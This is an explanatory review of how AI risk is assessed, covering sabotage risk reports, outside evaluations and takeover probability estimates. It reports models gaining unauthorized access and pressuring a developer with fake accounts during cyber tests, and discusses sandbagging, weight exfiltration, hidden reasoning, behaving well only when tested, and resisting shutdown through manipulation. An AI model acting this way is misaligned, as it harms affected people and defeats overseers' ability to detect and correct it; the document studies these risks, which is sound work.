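A developer can also assess its own models and ask outsiders to criticize the result. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible." It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, including a model doing deliberately poor work on safety research, corrupting its successors' training data, escaping with its own weights, and distorting decisions inside a major government.

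METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the general claims behind the rating, which concern Claude Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

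METR agreed with the rating and with the claim about reliability, and mostly agreed with the other two. It mainly doubted that a model would have to write down a bad intention before acting on it. If training had penalized suspicious reasoning, the model might have learned to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning and still act on them, much as people act from habit. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4. It also criticized Anthropic for not explaining how hard some kinds of sabotage would be, such as corrupting training data. Even a weak model might manage this if a company took no precautions.

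METR's review improved Anthropic's report. Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The number of significant problems METR listed fell from six to three between drafts.

But METR could not independently verify everything. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, though it made no changes. METR saw the full report and judged the redactions in the public version reasonable, since they mostly protected technical details that would help competitors.

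### A rising rating

In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the sabotage risk very low but not negligible, this time for Opus 4.6. In April it called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low."

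Anthropic's argument has changed along with the rating. In 2025 it could point to Opus 4's trouble with long tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins the corresponding section with the claim that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities," meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Several later claims depend on this one, because finding no misbehavior is reassuring only if misbehavior would leave traces.

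Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If evaluators would find the tendency 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model hides it well enough that they would find it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7%. Anthropic lists the possibility that it has underestimated covert capabilities among the report's limitations.

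METR has sometimes accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. METR (2026) found inadequate evidence for the company's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field. The conclusion was probably right, but a company that reuses a weak argument for a more capable model could reach a wrong one.

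METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even a well-reasoned argument can fail if its facts are wrong. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the company ran 133 million contractor chats without them from May 2025 to April 2026. An assessor who read only the description of the filters would have missed this.

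Anthropic also overlooked some of its own incidents at first. After the attack on Hugging Face, it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

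### Models that recognize tests

If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, then

measured rate of misbehavior = real rate × share of tests it does not recognize

A model that misbehaves 20% of the time in real use, but recognizes four out of five tests and behaves well on those, would misbehave in 4% of tests overall. A much safer model that misbehaves 4% of the time in real use and never recognizes a test would get the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

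The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when tested, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

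Evaluators can learn from a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, if it writes the suspicion down. In its 2025 review, METR objected that a model might learn to recognize tests without writing this down, and thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling that out. METR recommended testing directly whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, ideally after training them to do this well.

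METR's Frontier Risk Report gave little weight to staged demonstrations and standard tests of a model's tendencies. It relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on models cheating in difficult tasks. Records of real work avoid some of the weaknesses of staged tests, but they cover only the opportunities a model has had so far. For example, they can't show what a model would do with access to a power grid if it has never had that access.

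### Slow harm and harm by groups

Many tests give one agent one task and end within hours or days. The tasks that led to the Hugging Face attack were like this, and OpenAI had not planned for agents that worked together. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise found that a single agent's behavior is a poor guide to how a team will behave. Evaluators who want to assess a group therefore have to test the whole group, with the tools and communication channels it will have in use.

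Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release, whereas the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by sending questions to a model.

METR's approach is to periodically assess a company instead of a single model, which would catch gradual changes in how much access agents have. Anthropic's reports also cover one slow form of sabotage, in which models do slightly worse safety research across many projects. METR wanted more attention to how models might steer such research in an unhelpful direction, since a team could waste months on the wrong question even if every experiment was well done.

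These assessments don't cover the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That loss doesn't require any agent to misbehave, so an evaluator who looked for means, motive and opportunity could clear every agent while people still lost influence over the economy. The sabotage reports aren't presented as covering this risk, and it is reasonable for an assessment to have a limited scope. But readers could mistake a finding of low sabotage risk for a finding of low risk overall.

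### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited a group of outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, for two days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days at OpenAI in total.

OpenAI chose the dates and questions that the investigators could examine. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's response, and its plans to fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the research model that had done most of the damage or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all very long, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

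The short visits nearly led to at least one mistake. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE," a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

OpenAI could redact unpublished information, and it limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and they acknowledge that this worry affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They say that they stand by their findings, that OpenAI was forthcoming with data, and that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

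The reply is reasonable for the questions they studied, such as why the agents attacked. But the public also wanted to know why OpenAI took so long to notice the attack, and for that it has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators have much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Working on site can also help protect secrets, because evaluators can examine sensitive systems without taking copies away.

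The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators such access in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving it and would publish its results. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no equity in the company.

Evaluators who are given access may still not be free to report what they find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company removed nothing. For the review that METR published two weeks later, Anthropic could still redact unpublished information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered.

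METR is limited more by permission than by money, because it can't investigate inside a company without an invitation. It took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In August it reported new funding commitments of around $71 million.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove them false. For example, a company might claim that its monitors cover every internal agent, and an evaluator could look for one they miss. This would let someone with access to the evidence challenge the company's safety case. The company would still choose the claims, so evaluators would need the freedom to investigate risks it left out.

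Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass them. Evaluators would take unresolved serious concerns to the company's board, and then to a government body if the board failed to act.

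## Whether the probability of catastrophe can be estimated

Company risk reports mostly describe the danger from a model in words such as "very low." Other people give a numerical probability for a larger danger, that AI will end humanity or permanently deprive it of power over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%. People who disagree this much may have different evidence, but they may also mean different things by "catastrophe" or by "probability."

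### What the number can mean

A probability can be estimated from how often something has happened before. An insurer, for example, counts the accidents of past drivers to estimate the chance that a similar driver will crash. There are no past AI catastrophes to count. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider other events that might be used instead, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and conclude that none reveals whether people will lose control of a very powerful AI.

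A probability can also come from a model of how something works. No one has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

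The remaining option is to treat probability as a degree of belief. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance considers it as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of 20. People can hold such beliefs about events that have never happened and can revise them as evidence arrives, but two sensible people may still reach very different estimates. Every estimate in this debate is a degree of belief, even if it was calculated, because the inputs to the calculation are beliefs too.

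### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six claims about the world by 2070. The claims concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. Carlsmith assigns each claim a probability that assumes all the earlier claims are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives an estimate of the chance that all the claims are true.

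| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
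| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Modest changes to the probability of each step have a large effect on the result. Raising each probability by 10 percentage points, capped at 100%, gives about 13%. Lowering each by 10 points gives about 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that seemed possible to him, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

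Someone who thinks the progress of the past few years has confirmed the first two claims, and who keeps the same probabilities for the other four, gets about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those four are harder to judge from experience so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access nobody had given them, but they caused far less than $1 trillion in damage.

Carlsmith regards the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound, because AI systems could also take power in ways that skip a step. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. But the product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are about right, and Carlsmith asks readers to hold them "very lightly."

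### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list the ways humanity could survive. They give a reason to doubt each one:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI has improved quickly, and companies are devoting a great deal of money and talent to it.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI. But every country and company would have to give up something valuable, and each would be tempted to cheat.
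- **Alignment:** powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity. But it may compete with people for resources, or resist their attempts to control it.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a goal. But no safety measure is perfect.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%, and at 10% each, it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 10% figure unreasonably optimistic. They point out that someone who is 80% sure of a plateau still needs to be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to bring the chance of destruction down to 5%.

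The 6% estimate from Cappelen and colleagues is for a different event from Carlsmith's 5%. It covers the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's stops at 2070. Cappelen and colleagues count both a drastic, lasting fall in population and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices as destruction. They do not count a future in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives, which Carlsmith might well count as a catastrophe.

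The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of routes may be incomplete, in which case the method gives an upper bound. For instance, many powerful AI systems might exist at once, and the friendly ones might restrain the hostile ones. If this fifth route also had a 50% chance of failing, the total would fall from 6% to 3%.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the point but doubt that it matters much. They compare their list to the obvious reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. A friend who doesn't come usually has one of those reasons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have been to many parties and know why guests don't come, but nobody has seen a civilization go through the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

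### How framing and correlation change the total

The two methods place the burden of proof on different people. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), observes that debates about AI usually assume humanity will survive and then ask what could go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues instead have a decision-maker assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could prevent it. A person who finds every specific story about the future implausible will get a low estimate of the risk from Carlsmith's method and a high one from theirs.

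The number of steps in the argument can also affect the estimate. Carlsmith wrote another version with only three claims, and gave them probabilities that again multiply to about 5%. But someone with no firm opinions might answer 50% to every question, which gives 1.6% for the six claims and 12.5% for the three.

Correlation can have an even larger effect. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the four survival routes independently has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Any one route then has a 50% chance of failing. But the chance that all four fail is about 33%, roughly five times the 6% that comes from multiplying the four 50% chances together.

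The method of Cappelen and colleagues allows for this, because each probability assumes that the earlier routes have failed. In the example, the failure of one route is strong evidence that control is hard, so the chance that the next one fails should rise from 50% to 82%. But people may not adjust their answers enough, and Carlsmith warns of the same mistake in his own chain of probabilities.

Attempting one route can also improve the chances of another. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that even a temporary ban would give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight. If the ban eventually collapsed, the second route would have failed, but the last two could still be more likely to succeed because of it.

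People are also unsure of each probability. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty is this wide. For example, suppose a chain has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%. The product is 25% in one case out of four and 0.5% or less in the other three. The average is 6.5%, although the risk is probably far lower. But a government that has to decide now can't tell which case it is in, so it still faces a 6.5% chance of catastrophe. The wide uncertainty is mainly a reason to find out more.

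### Would oversight work?

Oversight, the last of the four routes, depends on detecting a dangerous AI and then disabling it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can work forever. Every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a switch that might jam or a person watching a screen. AI also keeps getting more capable, and protection will sometimes lag behind. If the systems prove safe, companies will probably use the safety margin to build more capable ones.

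Small risks add up over a long enough period. With a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, the cumulative chance is about 4% by 2070 but 63% over a thousand years. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it halved every decade, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 2%. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that any fixed set of safeguards will last for millennia, but it is much weaker as a forecast for the next few decades.

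Engineers estimate risks like this with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where they have no records of how often a part fails, they ask experts for a judgment. A very small tree for oversight has two branches, because people may fail to detect a dangerous AI in time, or may detect it and fail to disable it. With invented probabilities of 30% for the first failure and 20% for the second,

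chance that oversight fails = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous AI arises, the risk of disaster is 4.4%. Halving the failure rate of monitoring lowers this to 3.2%, while halving the failure rate of the off switch lowers it only to 3.7%. The comparison can be useful even if nobody trusts the 10%, because changing that figure scales both results by the same factor.

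The attack on Hugging Face suggests that detection is the weaker part, since OpenAI took days to notice it.

A more capable AI could also make itself harder to disable. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed this in a lecture series in Toronto in November. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that an AI facing a government shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble.

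An AI that is good at hiding would probably also be good at this kind of manipulation, so the two branches of the tree are not independent. If such an AI had a 60% chance of escaping detection and, if detected, a 50% chance of resisting shutdown, oversight would fail 80% of the time. Evidence that oversight works on today's agents is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on much more capable ones.

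### What experts and forecasters estimate

The usual source for an estimate is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. One version of the question asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got this version. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. When a question set a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%.

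*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that on other questions in the survey, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 38% figure comes from a question that assumed AI would outperform people at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). People who doubt that assumption would give a lower overall risk.

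In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament. AI experts and people with a good record of forecasting other events estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The table compares their estimates with those from the survey and from an audience at a Harvard event on AI risk.

| Group | Outcome | Median | Spread |
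|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean of 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Forecasting experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from near 0% to 1% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Between 40% and 60% | Mean of 50.5% |

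The Harvard result mostly shows how much estimates depend on who answers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and the question added the condition that AI development continues "unimpeded." The researchers in the 2023 survey also chose whether to respond, and critics suspect that those who did were unusually worried.

More discussion didn't settle the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the tournament's report, which found that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to general worldviews that had little to do with AI.

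The survey and the tournament also date from 2022 and 2023, before agents could work for days or cooperate in groups of hundreds. The people who took part might answer quite differently now.

Estimates by famous individuals are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%, but warns that many experts give no date and define doom differently. Amodei's figure, for example, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization," which could include disasters that people survive.

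### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates. Their case has four parts:

1. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can reasonably be expected to accept.
2. Neither past frequencies nor a tested theory supports any particular estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.
3. The remaining estimates are personal judgments that differ by a factor of 100 or more, and nobody can find out whose judgment is best.
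4. Governments should therefore not base costly restrictions on them.

The third claim applies even to forecasters with excellent records, because a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can estimate the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event, and the other does the same except that it never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident of telling them apart, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

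They suspect that many estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high estimate can be a way to show commitment to the cause. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem, since most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

Numerical estimates can also mislead the people who use them. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

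One reply is that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every decision implies something about them. Carlsmith writes that our actions often "express 'bets'" about the future even if we make no forecast. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that costs 1,000. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it never names a figure.

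This reply is right that doing nothing also needs a justification. It does not show that the estimates are accurate, but it does show that a government does not need an exact number, since it only has to judge whether the risk is above or below the point where a measure becomes worthwhile. In the example, the median AI expert in the tournament would adopt the measure and the median forecasting expert would not, but both would adopt it if it cost a tenth as much.

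Narayanan and Kapoor recommend roughly this kind of policy, which suits a range of risk estimates and does some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for ordinary laws, but it is less convincing when the people who build a technology expose everyone else to its dangers.

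Another option is to estimate bounds instead of an exact number. Carlsmith's method might give a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe, and the method used by Cappelen and colleagues might give an upper bound, because it leaves out some routes to survival. The bounds would be only as reliable as the judgments behind them, and both methods would have to use the same date and the same definition of catastrophe.

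Scenarios can be analyzed without estimating their probabilities. RAND's study of extinction, for example, identified what an AI would need to kill everyone, and governments can watch for those conditions or try to prevent them. But governments with limited budgets would still have to decide which scenarios to prioritize, and that requires at least a rough sense of which are more likely.

Many decisions, including those governments make, depend on how much a particular measure would reduce the risk, which an overall probability doesn't show. The overall probability also depends on what people do. If companies respond to a high estimate by being more careful, catastrophe becomes less likely, and the estimate will look mistaken because of the precautions it prompted.

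### Two positions in November 2026

Christiano began his Toronto lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." In such a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and nobody could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published on November 16, he said the risk for the following year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that AI much better than people at almost everything would exist within a year unless development slowed.

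In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano spoke as a private citizen, not for the board. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These results are good evidence that AI is improving very quickly, but weaker evidence about whether such systems would try to take power or could succeed. Christiano relies mainly on his own judgment for those two questions.

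A year without a takeover would do little to test his estimate. Someone who began the year thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% would lower the probability of the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%. His forecast about much more capable AI is easier to check, because he gives it a far higher probability and people would see signs of progress along the way.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its models to a rival that did not. He admits that few people share this view.

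Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out their own position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. The new essay also calls AI transformative, but predicts that people and organizations will adapt slowly, limiting how fast it changes society. It recommends many kinds of defense, of which alignment is only one, and argues that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central."

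Building resilience doesn't require a precise estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Hospitals that can work without their computers are useful in an ordinary outage, a criminal attack or an emergency shutdown of AI. Resilience would help much less after a takeover of the kind Christiano describes, because people could keep their hospitals running and still be unable to regain control. Someone who shares his estimate therefore has reason to want a slowdown as well as resilience.

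A year's pause in improving training methods is a small sacrifice if it substantially reduces a 10% risk of takeover, but a large one if the risk is a thousand times lower. Better protection against model theft is easier to agree on. It would be worth paying for even if Christiano is badly wrong about takeover, because criminals and hostile governments could misuse a stolen model even if it had no goals of its own.
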